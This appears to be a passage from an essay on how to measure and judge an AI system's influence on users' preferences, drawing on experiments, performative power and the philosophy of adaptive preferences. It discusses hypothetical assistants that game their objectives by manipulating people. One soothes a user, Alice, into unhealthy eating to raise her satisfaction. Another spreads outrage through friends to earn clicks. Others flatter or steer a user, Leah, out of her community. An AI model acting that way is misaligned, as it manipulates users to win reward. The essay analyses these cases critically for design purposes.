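The 0.8 is invented, and an ordinary holdout can't measure the real value. If we replace 0.8 with $b$, the population moves by $1/(1-b)$, which is 2 when $b$ is 0.5 and 10 when $b$ is 0.9. The holdout estimate is 1 in every case. It can also overstate the effect if people react against each other's views, since the population moves by only 0.67 when $b$ is $-0.5$.

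Social influence also takes time. If people respond to each other in rounds, the shift of 5 builds up as 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, reaching only 2.44 after three rounds. A short experiment could miss about half of the effect even if it included everyone.

### Three meanings of "without the system"

The example gives three different values for the system's influence on its users. The last row assumes that a rival system has a direct effect of 0.6 instead of 1.

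| Comparison | Her shift in the comparison | Influence of the system |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't use it, but everyone else does | 4 | 1 |
| Nobody uses it | 0 | 5 |
| Everyone uses the rival system | 3 | 2 |

Someone deciding whether to quit needs the first comparison, a government considering a ban needs the second, and a company choosing between two versions needs the third. Felton (2026) points out that published trials of social media typically estimate the first comparison, because the participant quits while many of her peers keep using the platform. The deactivation experiments described earlier have this design.

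The individual and collective comparisons can have opposite signs. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 US college students what TikTok and Instagram were worth to them. They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate her own account for four weeks, and then how much she would need if the other participating students at her university were deactivating too. Finally, they asked whether she would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone including herself to deactivate. The researchers told students that they would carry out the large-scale deactivation if they recruited two thirds of the university.

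*Product market traps in social media* (2026), the researchers' later summary, gives these averages for TikTok users.

| What the student values | Average value |
|---|---|
| Keeping TikTok while others keep it | $55 |
| Keeping TikTok while others on campus leave | $39 |
| TikTok being available to the whole campus, herself included | −$24 |

These users would pay $24 to have TikTok removed for everyone on campus, but would want $55 to give it up alone. This implies that being the only one without TikTok is about $79 worse for them than nobody on campus having it. A held-out user is in roughly that position, so a holdout would compare users with people the platform has made worse off.

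The most common reason students gave for using a product they wished didn't exist was fear of missing out. The 2023 draft also tested whether the method itself produced negative values by repeating it with map apps, whose value stayed large and positive. But the students were predicting how a month without TikTok would feel, and they put the chance that the Instagram version would happen at only about 45%. Their answers also concern welfare, which can fall without any change in beliefs or tastes.

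What people would use instead also depends on who else leaves. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and Jiménez-Durán found that people value other social apps more under a collective TikTok ban than if only they leave TikTok. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that the share of users who valued Instagram more in the collective case exceeded the share who valued it less by 25 percentage points, and that the gap for YouTube was 16 points. So the substitution Allcott and colleagues measured when individuals left may not predict what would happen if everyone left.

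There is also weak evidence that the benefits of restrictions last longer when the restrictions are collective. In interviews for the UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), lasting benefits for 13- to 17-year-olds seemed more likely when adults presented limits as a shared norm, alongside education and practical guidance. The pilots weren't designed to establish cause and effect.

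### Randomising whole groups

Vaccine researchers have long dealt with interference, because vaccinating one person protects others. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* recounts how Hudgens and Halloran defined the relevant effects for a *two-stage randomised trial*. In such a trial, researchers first randomly assign each group, such as a village, to a level of coverage, then randomly choose who within the group receives the treatment.

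Suppose a company did this with university campuses, and the linear example held separately on each one.

| Share using the system | Average shift of users | Average shift of held-out people | Campus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

At 80% coverage, the trial can estimate four effects:

- The *direct effect* compares users with held-out people on the same campus: 4.2 − 3.2 = 1.
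- The *indirect effect* compares those held-out people with people on a campus without the system: 3.2 − 0 = 3.2.
- The *total effect* compares users with people on a campus without the system: 4.2 − 0 = 4.2.
- The *overall effect* compares the two campus averages: 4 − 0 = 4.

An ordinary holdout estimates only the direct effect. None of the four figures equals the 5 that full coverage would produce, though the company could extrapolate to it if the relationship between coverage and effect stayed linear. Norms may not spread linearly, since people might pick up a habit from others only once most have adopted it. Assigning some campuses to full coverage would let the company measure its effect without extrapolating.

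This design needs many groups, and it assumes that people influence each other within groups but not between them, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls *partial interference*. A health trial in Honduras, *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, used the two-stage design with villages and households. Its analysis also assumed that a person's outcome could depend on what share of households in the village received the intervention, but not on which ones. The second assumption is harder to accept on a social platform, where one popular account may matter more than a thousand others.

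*Graph Cluster Randomization* (2013) proposes dividing a social network into clusters of closely connected people and giving everyone in a cluster the same version, since online friendships don't divide neatly into villages. The researchers look for people whose friends mostly have the same version as they do, because their situation resembles full coverage. If a company flipped a coin for each person, someone with 20 friends would have about a 1 in 2 million chance of getting the new version along with all of them. If it flipped a coin for each cluster instead, and she and her friends fell into three clusters, the chance would be 1 in 8. The method then gives more weight to people whose situation was unlikely, which makes the estimate correct on average if the researchers have correctly specified whose exposure matters to whom.

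Even a few links between clusters can spoil the result. Suppose half the clusters use the system, and everyone gets 90% of her social influence from clusters with the same version as hers and 10% from the others. The difference $\Delta$ between the two sets of clusters then satisfies

$$\Delta = 1 + 0.8\,(0.9 - 0.1)\,\Delta,$$

so $\Delta$ is about 2.8 instead of 5. If 25% of the influence crosses over, it is about 1.7. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) makes the same point more generally: with the wrong model of exposure, neither individual nor cluster randomisation gives an unbiased answer, but clustering can reduce the bias in some cases.

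Assigning whole clusters of users makes the estimate noisier. In the earlier calculation, the company needed 17,400 people per group to detect a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. If it assigns clusters of 1,000 people and 1% of the variation in attitudes lies between clusters, it needs about $1 + 999 \times 0.01 \approx 11$ times as many, or 191,000 per group, which is still feasible for a large platform. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes cluster experiments at Meta and a related design at LinkedIn.

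A company can also release a system in one region months before another. If the regions are separate, researchers can compare a population where everyone has the system with one where nobody has ever had it, and a deactivation experiment provides neither. But the comparison assumes that the regions would otherwise have developed alike, which is doubtful if the company launched first where it expected the fastest growth. A handful of regions also gives few independent comparisons, and they end when the last region gets the system. The method was well suited to Facebook's early spread from one US college to the next, but it doesn't suit an assistant that launches worldwide on one day.

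### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure for the third comparison, in which everyone gets a different system. Let $z_i$ be data about user $i$ now, and $z_i^a$ what the data would be if the firm took action $a$, such as adopting a new ranking. Let $d$ be a measure of distance. For a firm with $n$ users, *performative power* is

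$$P = \max_a \frac{\mathbb{E}[d(z_1, z_1^a)] + \dots + \mathbb{E}[d(z_n, z_n^a)]}{n},$$

which is the largest average change that the firm could cause. The data might be what each person watches or, if someone could measure it, what she believes.

A firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by changing its users. Hardt and colleagues compare a firm that fits a predictor to existing data with one that also steers people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They prove that steering can reduce the firm's average prediction error by at most $4LP$, where $P$ is the firm's performative power and $L$ is how sensitive the error is to changes in the data. If $P$ is close to zero, the firm gains little from steering.

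In one of their models, competition between two firms with interchangeable services reduces each firm's power to zero. But Hardt and colleagues note that firms with little individual power could still shift the population significantly if they colluded, so the result is less reassuring about influence on a whole society. Firms that train similar AI models might have a similar effect without colluding.

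Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the power of search engines with a browser extension that randomly rearranged results. They collected about 57,000 searches from more than 80 people over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two cut them by more than half. When the extension also added adverts or shopping boxes, the first result lost 66% of its clicks.

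These effects are large, but they are only on clicks. To get from one person's response to performative power over a whole population, Hardt and colleagues assume that what a viewer consumes doesn't depend on what the system recommends to others. That assumption seems reasonable for most searches but could fail badly for political opinions. In the linear example, the firm could change the average opinion by 5 by switching the system off, but an experiment on individuals would measure a change of 1.

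### Many writers, one model

Language models could produce a large common shift because so many people use the same few models. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after expert feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to three language models and compared the revisions using a numerical representation of meaning.

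The students made fairly small changes, in various directions. The three models made larger changes and all moved the essays in the same direction, to a region where no human-written essay had been. They did this even when told to make only minimal edits. The comparison is unusually direct because a student and a model can each revise the same draft, whereas a person can't go through both conditions from the same starting point. But it shows only what models do to a text, and a writer might reject many of their edits.

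The same paper reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a language model. Of those 55, 28 used the model little or not at all to generate text. Extensive use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took neither side, but participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

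Findings from other research are more consistent about style than about content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises controlled studies in which people wrote more similar essays with a model's help, or more similar stories when it gave them ideas. It also describes an analysis of 880,000 texts that found language models made the writing more uniform but left the core content the same.

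Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, offer a model of how this could happen. Each writer has a preferred style $r_i$, the language model has a style $q$, and the writer's own style settles at

$$(1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda q,$$

where $\lambda$ is how strongly she conforms. Suppose one writer prefers short sentences 20% of the time and another 80%, while the model uses them 40% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the writers settle at 30% and 60%, so the gap between them halves. If the developer keeps retraining the model on what the two of them write, its style moves to 50% and theirs to 35% and 65%. The gap is again 30 points.

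In the retrained case, the two writers' average is 50% before and after, so a holdout comparison of averages alone would find no effect. Researchers should also compare the spread of styles or opinions. Even this would miss some of the change if held-out writers pick up the model's style from what they read.

Thejaswi and colleagues also find that personalised models can preserve differences between writers. They show how people can become more uniform than is good for them collectively, because a writer who conforms gains clarity but ignores the value of her distinctive style to others. This resembles the students' problem with TikTok. Their result is theoretical, though, and was tested only on synthetic data.

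### Paths through other people

A path-specific objective that protects one user's taste can still reward the system for changing her friend's. Suppose the system shows one item to Ana and then one to her friend Ben. Ana's click rate is 0.6 for gardening and 0.4 for outrage. If she sees outrage, she shares it with Ben, and his click rate for outrage rises from 0.4 to 0.9. His click rate for gardening is 0.6 whichever item Ana sees.

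If only Ana's taste is delicate, showing them both outrage scores 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, and showing them both gardening scores 1.2, so the system gains by changing Ben's taste through Ana. The numbers are the same as in the first reader's example, with a second person in place of the second period. If Ben's taste is delicate too, outrage for Ana can score at most 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, and the gain disappears. So the designers must protect all users' tastes together, and their default must describe a whole population without the system's influence. Mariano and Frasca's baseline does this.

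The incentive also depends on how training assigns credit. Suppose developers test two versions and one spreads outrage between friends. If they randomise individuals, that version raises clicks in both groups and gains little advantage. If they randomise clusters of friends, it gets credit for the extra clicks. Randomising clusters measures population effects better, but it can also bring back an incentive to produce them. Developers could avoid this by using cluster experiments to monitor users' attitudes, but not to select the version with the most clicks.

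Removing the incentive wouldn't stop small side effects from adding up. For example, the influence budget in *Constructive Alignment* could limit the distance between each user and her baseline to 1. If designers estimate the baseline from held-out individuals, each user is at 5 and her baseline is at 4, so the system stays within its limit for every user while moving the population by 5. To keep the population's shift to 1, the designers would have to limit each direct effect to 0.2, which they could work out only if they knew how strong social influence was. Natural-shifts reward has the same problem if its probabilities come from an ordinary control group, because 4 points of the system's own influence then count as natural.

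Limits on how far an assistant can move each user also ignore direction. If an assistant moves each of a million people by one point in a random direction, the average changes by only about 0.001 points. If it moves them all the same way, the average changes by a full point, even though each person is still only one point from their baseline. Designers would therefore need to limit the average shift as well as each person's.

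## Which version of a person sets the standard

Suppose designers knew exactly how a user would have developed without their system. They would still need a reason to judge the system by that version of her. The usual reason rests on two premises:

1. Preferences that a system caused have no authority to judge what the system did.
2. The preferences the person would otherwise have had do have that authority.

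So designers should judge the system by the preferences she would otherwise have had. (Designers who use a baseline only as a safety margin can assume less.)

Leah, an invented user, is thirty and has always lived in a strict religious community. She asks an AI assistant for help with her accounts, and later asks it about doctrines she can't discuss at home. She talks to it most evenings for eight months and then leaves the community. Her parents stop speaking to her. Two years later she has a job in the city and says she is glad she left. Without the assistant, she would have stayed and been fairly content.

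| Who rates the two lives (0 to 10) | Staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Leah before she used the assistant | 6 | 3 |
| Leah two years later, if she stays | 6 | 3 |
| Leah two years later, if she leaves | 2 | 9 |

Staying is better by 3 points under the preferences she would have had without the assistant, so by that standard the assistant harmed her, but leaving is better by 7 points under the preferences she has now.

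### Preferences that the system caused

The argument for ignoring preferences that a system has caused is that the system could otherwise produce its own approval. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified. If her satisfaction were enough to justify the assistant's behaviour, the same reasoning would justify any assistant that was good at soothing people.

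But the premise also rules out evidence that most people would accept. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. *Constructive Alignment* points out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Moral and civic education tries to instil fairness, tolerance and self-control, and public health programmes try to change people's desire to smoke. If a campaign persuades someone to give up smoking and she is grateful ten years later, her gratitude is some evidence that the campaign did her good, even though the campaign caused it.

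The premise fits especially badly with what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls *aspiration*, the effort to acquire a value one doesn't yet fully have. Someone might take a course on opera because she suspects she is missing something. She can't yet say what is good about opera, and she needs the taste she hopes to acquire to judge whether the course was worthwhile. If we ignore that taste because the course caused it, we are left judging the course by the untrained taste she was trying to outgrow. If she would have given up without an assistant's help, she never comes to like opera on her natural trajectory. A penalty for leaving that trajectory would discourage the assistant from giving her the help she asked for.

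Leah's case is less clear, because she may have asked about doctrine to strengthen her faith. The assistant would then have given her a value she wasn't trying to acquire.

It seems more plausible to claim only that a preference caused by an influence is poor evidence that the outcome was good when the influence would have produced approval either way. This explains the difference between Alice and the former smoker. The assistant would have soothed Alice however badly she ate, but a campaign that left people sicker would probably not have kept their gratitude for ten years.

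Researchers can test this for groups of people. In the stock-advice trial by Rahman and colleagues, participants tended to agree with whichever ranking the researchers had assigned to the AI, so their agreement is weak evidence for any one ranking. If an assistant could make secular users just as glad to have joined a strict community, Leah's gladness would be weak evidence that leaving was good for her.

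Even if designers should ignore every preference their system caused, the preferences users would have without it are not necessarily a good standard, because both sets of preferences could be unreliable.

### Preferences that deprivation shaped

An *adaptive preference* is one a person forms by adjusting to the options she has. The standard example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the criterion of justice if a lack of options may have shaped those wants. A utilitarian who counts only wants would have to say the fox loses nothing by going without grapes he thinks are sour. A natural-trajectory standard has the same problem. If Leah never wanted to study because no woman in her community had done so, by that standard she loses nothing by not studying.

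The economist Amartya Sen worried that severely deprived people can learn to be content with very little. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes his remark that someone ill-fed and ill can score highly on happiness after acquiring "realistic" desires. His best-known evidence comes from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. As Jessica Begon recounts in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), widows suffered more malnutrition than widowers, but only 2.5% of widows called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers. A health service that relied on these answers would have prioritized the men.

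Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes Indian women she met. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less for heavier work and refused to promote them. She didn't complain, because she thought this was how things were and would stay. Vasanti spent years in an abusive marriage and seems to have thought that abuse was painful but part of women's lot.

Nussbaum also visited a desert area of Andhra Pradesh where women were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme set out to raise their awareness. Afterwards they petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were happy with the improvements and wouldn't have chosen to go back.

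The two premises above imply that we should judge the programme unfavourably. It caused both the women's discontent and their approval of the changes, so neither can count in its favour. Without the programme, the women would have remained content, so by their natural preferences it only disturbed them. I doubt many people would accept this conclusion, and anyone who disagrees must reject at least one of the premises.

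Nussbaum looks for a position between *subjective welfarism*, which treats all existing preferences as equally good grounds for social choice, and *Platonism*, which in her sense treats what people want as irrelevant to what is good for them. Judging people by their natural trajectory is close to subjective welfarism, because it replaces their actual preferences with hypothetical ones without considering whether the hypothetical ones deserve any weight. Nussbaum starts from a list of central *capabilities*, which are real opportunities to do or be certain things, such as being healthy and safe from violence. Everyone should have these opportunities, including people who have learned not to want them, but nobody has to use them.

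Other people's manipulation can also shape a natural trajectory. Suppose the elders taught Leah that outsiders would hurt her, and stopped her from finding out whether this was true. In that case, they caused her wish to stay just as the assistant caused her wish to leave. If we can't use her new preferences to judge the assistant because it caused them, we can't use her old ones to judge the elders either. Her old preferences also seem a poor guide to whether she should have listened to anyone else.

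Path-specific objectives stop the assistant from gaining by changing Leah, whoever formed her earlier beliefs and whether or not her default beliefs are admirable. That is a good defence of these objectives if a baseline only has to prevent this gain. But it doesn't make her default beliefs the right standard for judging whether leaving was good for her.

### When adapted preferences deserve respect

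If designers could dismiss any preference that seems adaptive, they could override almost anyone, because nearly all preferences adapt to circumstances. Nussbaum agrees that there is usually nothing wrong with an adult who no longer hopes to be the world's best opera singer. On Elster's account, a fox who knowingly cultivated a taste for lower-hanging fruit wouldn't have an adaptive preference in the worrying sense, because he wouldn't be fooling himself. A person may know that her options shaped what she wants and, after thinking it over, still be content with it. It is hard to see why her preference should count for less than one formed with more options.

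According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Serene Khader's book of the same name, Khader defines adaptive preferences as those that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that form in conditions that don't support flourishing, and that people might be persuaded to change after scrutinising them and experiencing better conditions. This definition doesn't imply that anyone is irrational.

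Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make, and an assistant could make all of them with Leah. If she stays only because she would otherwise lose her home, it could mistake a choice among bad options for a real preference. It could also overlook a trade-off. Khader's example is a woman who cares about her health but risks HIV infection to avoid angering the husband she depends on for money and safety. The third mistake is to see an unfamiliar way of life as a deprived one. If Leah had close friends, useful work and a faith that mattered to her, her preference for staying might not meet even the first of Khader's conditions.

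The reviewer asks why we should call a preference adaptive when the person is choosing sensibly and only her circumstances are bad. This objection is useful for designers because it suggests improving people's options before trying to change what they want. An assistant could tell Leah how to open a bank account or get a school certificate without trying to change what she believes.

Many disabled people value their lives as they are. In a related objection, Elizabeth Barnes argues that Nussbaum's approach would wrongly dismiss this as adaptation because these people lack something on Nussbaum's list. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, she doubts that the majority's intuitions give much insight into a minority's well-being. The same doubt applies to secular engineers' intuitions about life in Leah's community.

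Begon argues that the term "adaptive preference" covers two faults. A preference can be a poor guide to a person's own interests, as in the fable of the fox and the sour grapes, or a poor guide to what she is entitled to. A malnourished widow may rationally prefer to feed her children first. Her preference may be a good guide to her interests in a terrible situation, but it doesn't show that she is owed less food or health care than a widower.

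Begon thinks a preference is a poor guide to what someone is entitled to if they formed it without the central capabilities. She contrasts someone who joins a religious order freely, knowing the alternatives, with a woman in a patriarchal society who accepts the same lack of comforts because she never had a choice. Leah is closer to the second case, since she was born into her community and knew little else. By this test, she was entitled to an education and a safe way to leave even if she wanted neither. But that doesn't show that leaving would be good for her, and it doesn't justify an assistant in persuading her to leave.

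### Selves that can't assess each other

Leah's earlier self had also never lived anywhere else, which weakens her as a judge. Her rating of 3 for leaving was largely a guess. She would still be guessing on her natural trajectory, because without the assistant she would never have found out what leaving was like.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* when a person can't know what it is like until she has had it and it also changes what she values. Becoming a parent is a common example. According to Oxford University Press's summary (2021), Paul concludes that there may be no satisfactory reasons for making a choice about such an experience, at least on certain common assumptions, including some from standard decision theory.

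Edna Ullmann-Margalit discussed the problem earlier in *Big Decisions* (2017). She suggests that decision theory works only for middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. In *Opting*, she contrasts *opting*, where someone faces a big, self-transforming decision, with *converting* and *drifting*. A drifter changes her life through many small steps, without seeing any of them as the big decision. Drifting may best describe Leah's eight months, because each evening she decided only whether to ask another question. If so, she never made a big decision for any standard of rational choice to assess.

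Leah's later self has the advantage of having lived both lives, but she has also adapted to life outside the community. If she had stayed, she would have kept adapting to life inside it.

Richard Pettigrew would let all of a person's selves count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says he wrote his book on the subject after trying for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour remaining child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes that a person in this position should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values.

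Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, first rejects three simpler solutions. One says that a person's deepest values don't really change. Another gives her higher-order values, which rank the sets of values she might have. The last says that one set of values is correct for everyone. His own solution is a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value:

$$U(o) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(o),$$

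where $u_i(o)$ is how good outcome $o$ is according to self $i$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1.

In a simple version for Leah, each outcome is rated by the selves who exist if it happens. Staying scores 6, because every self who exists in that life rates it at 6. Let $w$ be the weight of her later self. Leaving then scores

$$3(1 - w) + 9w = 3 + 6w,$$

which beats staying when $w$ is more than one half.

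This shows what the disagreement is about, but it doesn't settle the weights. If Leah weights her selves by years, with thirty behind her and fifty ahead, her later self gets a weight of 50/80 = 0.625 and leaving wins with a score of 6.75. If she reserves half the weight for the self who has to decide and divides the other half by years, her later self gets about 0.31 and leaving loses with about 4.9. Both weightings seem reasonable. She may also have sworn at the age of ten never to leave, and it isn't obvious how much weight, if any, that past self should get.

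Like real-time reward, the average requires her selves to use the same rating scale. If her later self feels exactly the same but tends to give lower ratings, and rates leaving at 7, leaving has the higher average only when $w$ is above 0.75.

Pettigrew proposes the average for someone choosing for herself. Using it as an AI system's objective creates a more serious problem, because the assistant could exploit it. If the assistant made Leah's later self so easy to please that she rated her life at 10, the weight needed for leaving to win could fall from 0.5 to about 0.43. Designers could prevent this by giving no weight to selves that the assistant created, but that would bring back the premise that caused preferences have no authority. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) treats autonomy as a separate question from rational choice and says that philosophers have hardly considered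 how preference change affects it.

### Asking beforehand

Designers could judge influence by whether the user agreed to it in advance. When Leah first asks about doctrine, the assistant might tell her that these conversations could weaken her faith and ask whether she wants to continue. If she says yes, she has consented to that influence, regardless of how her beliefs would have developed without the assistant.

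The strongest objection is that losing her faith would be a transformative experience for Leah. She can agree to take the risk, but she doesn't know what the loss would be like, so her consent is much less informed than consent to, say, a change in the assistant's tone. Her consent in the first month may also not cover what the assistant says in the seventh. The assistant could ask again every month, but the earlier conversations would already have partly shaped the person answering.

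Earlier consent can also hold a person to a standard they no longer accept. Alice told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asked it to ignore that instruction and order some. Her original instruction has some authority because she gave it specifically for moments of temptation. But if she has recovered and wants a burger on her birthday, it seems wrong for the assistant to enforce the old rule against her. Users need some way to change a standing instruction, but an assistant that gains from a change would have a reason to encourage one.

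### Preferences about changing

*Meta-preferences* are preferences about one's own preferences, including how they change. Leah might not mind if good arguments change her beliefs, but object if flattery does. Researchers including Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin think such preferences matter for AI systems. *Constructive Alignment* describes preferences as layered, from short-term wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values. It places higher-order preferences about which motives should guide action among the long-term commitments.

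This standard allows more change than one based on a person's natural trajectory. If Leah accepts changes that come from honest study, an assistant that helps her study can change her a great deal without wronging her. The standard also works well for people who aspire to change, such as the person on the opera course who wants her taste to change.

But meta-preferences have causes too. Many strict communities teach that doubt is a sin, so Leah may want to keep her faith no matter what. Respecting that wish would give the elders a permanent veto over any change in her faith, and setting it aside requires a reason for trusting her other preferences more. Going up another level doesn't help, because the same teaching could have shaped what she thinks of that wish. An assistant could also change her meta-preferences. If it first persuades her that open-minded people welcome every kind of influence,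 whatever it does next will satisfy her new meta-preferences.

### Asking afterwards

Leah now says she is glad she left. Her endorsement is easier to use as a standard than a counterfactual self's, because researchers can ask her for it. *Constructive Alignment* includes reflective endorsement among its aims for how people's values change.

The main objection is that Leah's endorsement may be a product of the influence. Alice also endorsed the result. And Leah would have endorsed staying if she had stayed, so endorsement can't show which outcome was better.

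Researchers could make the test harder to pass by waiting until Leah has stopped using the assistant, showing her how it steered the conversations, and introducing her to people who left and regretted it. If she is still glad, that is better evidence than a satisfaction rating on the day she left. But a break from the assistant doesn't undo any lasting changes it made to her, just as with people who stop using a social platform.

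Regret is probably more informative than approval. If an influence tends to make people approve of it, someone who regrets it does so despite that tendency. But regret isn't conclusive either. Pettigrew's 2017 draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves* describes Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the finished book wouldn't meet them. If an assistant helped her write it, she might be disappointed with the novel partly because she had become a better judge of novels.

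### Judging the influence itself

A *process test* evaluates how the system changed someone, regardless of what she ended up wanting. Suppose we have two sets of transcripts of Leah's conversations. In one, the assistant answered her questions, gave her the best replies from her own tradition's scholars, and suggested that she talk to people she trusted. In the other, it kept raising the subject of leaving, praised her intelligence whenever she expressed doubt, and never mentioned that some people regret leaving. In both cases she left, but would have stayed without the conversations.

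A comparison with her natural trajectory can't distinguish these two cases, because it covers only what she ended up believing. A process test can, and designers can apply it by reading the transcripts, without estimating what she would have believed otherwise. I think this makes it the most practical alternative for conversations, where an assistant's methods are at least partly visible. It is harder to apply to a feed, which may influence someone through thousands of posts that are each unobjectionable.

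One objection is that influence can pass every obvious test and still be very strong. In the stock-advice trial, the AI changed many more people's rankings when it connected the same facts to their own lives. Good teachers do this too, so a ban would rule out good teaching, but allowing it would let an assistant that talks to millions of people steer many of them in any direction.

Nussbaum raises a deeper objection to a pure process test. Begon quotes her discussion of videos that an Indian women's organisation made to show poor women what they could do. Nussbaum thinks the videos changed women's preferences for the better, but says nobody would call it progress if they had taught women to stay hidden at home or to accept physical abuse. On her view, people approve of the videos because they already believe that self-respect and economic independence are good. Begon agrees that a pure process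 test isn't enough, so her own test also requires that people have had the central capabilities.

Designers can test how much they rely on such beliefs by reversing the case. Suppose a secular user joins a strict religious community after eight months of the same kind of conversations, with the same honesty or the same flattery. Anyone who approves of the assistant's conduct in Leah's case but not in this one is judging the two ways of life as well as the influence. Nussbaum could accept that judgment if the community denies its members something on her list. A company whose assistant serves both users would have to defend the list to both.
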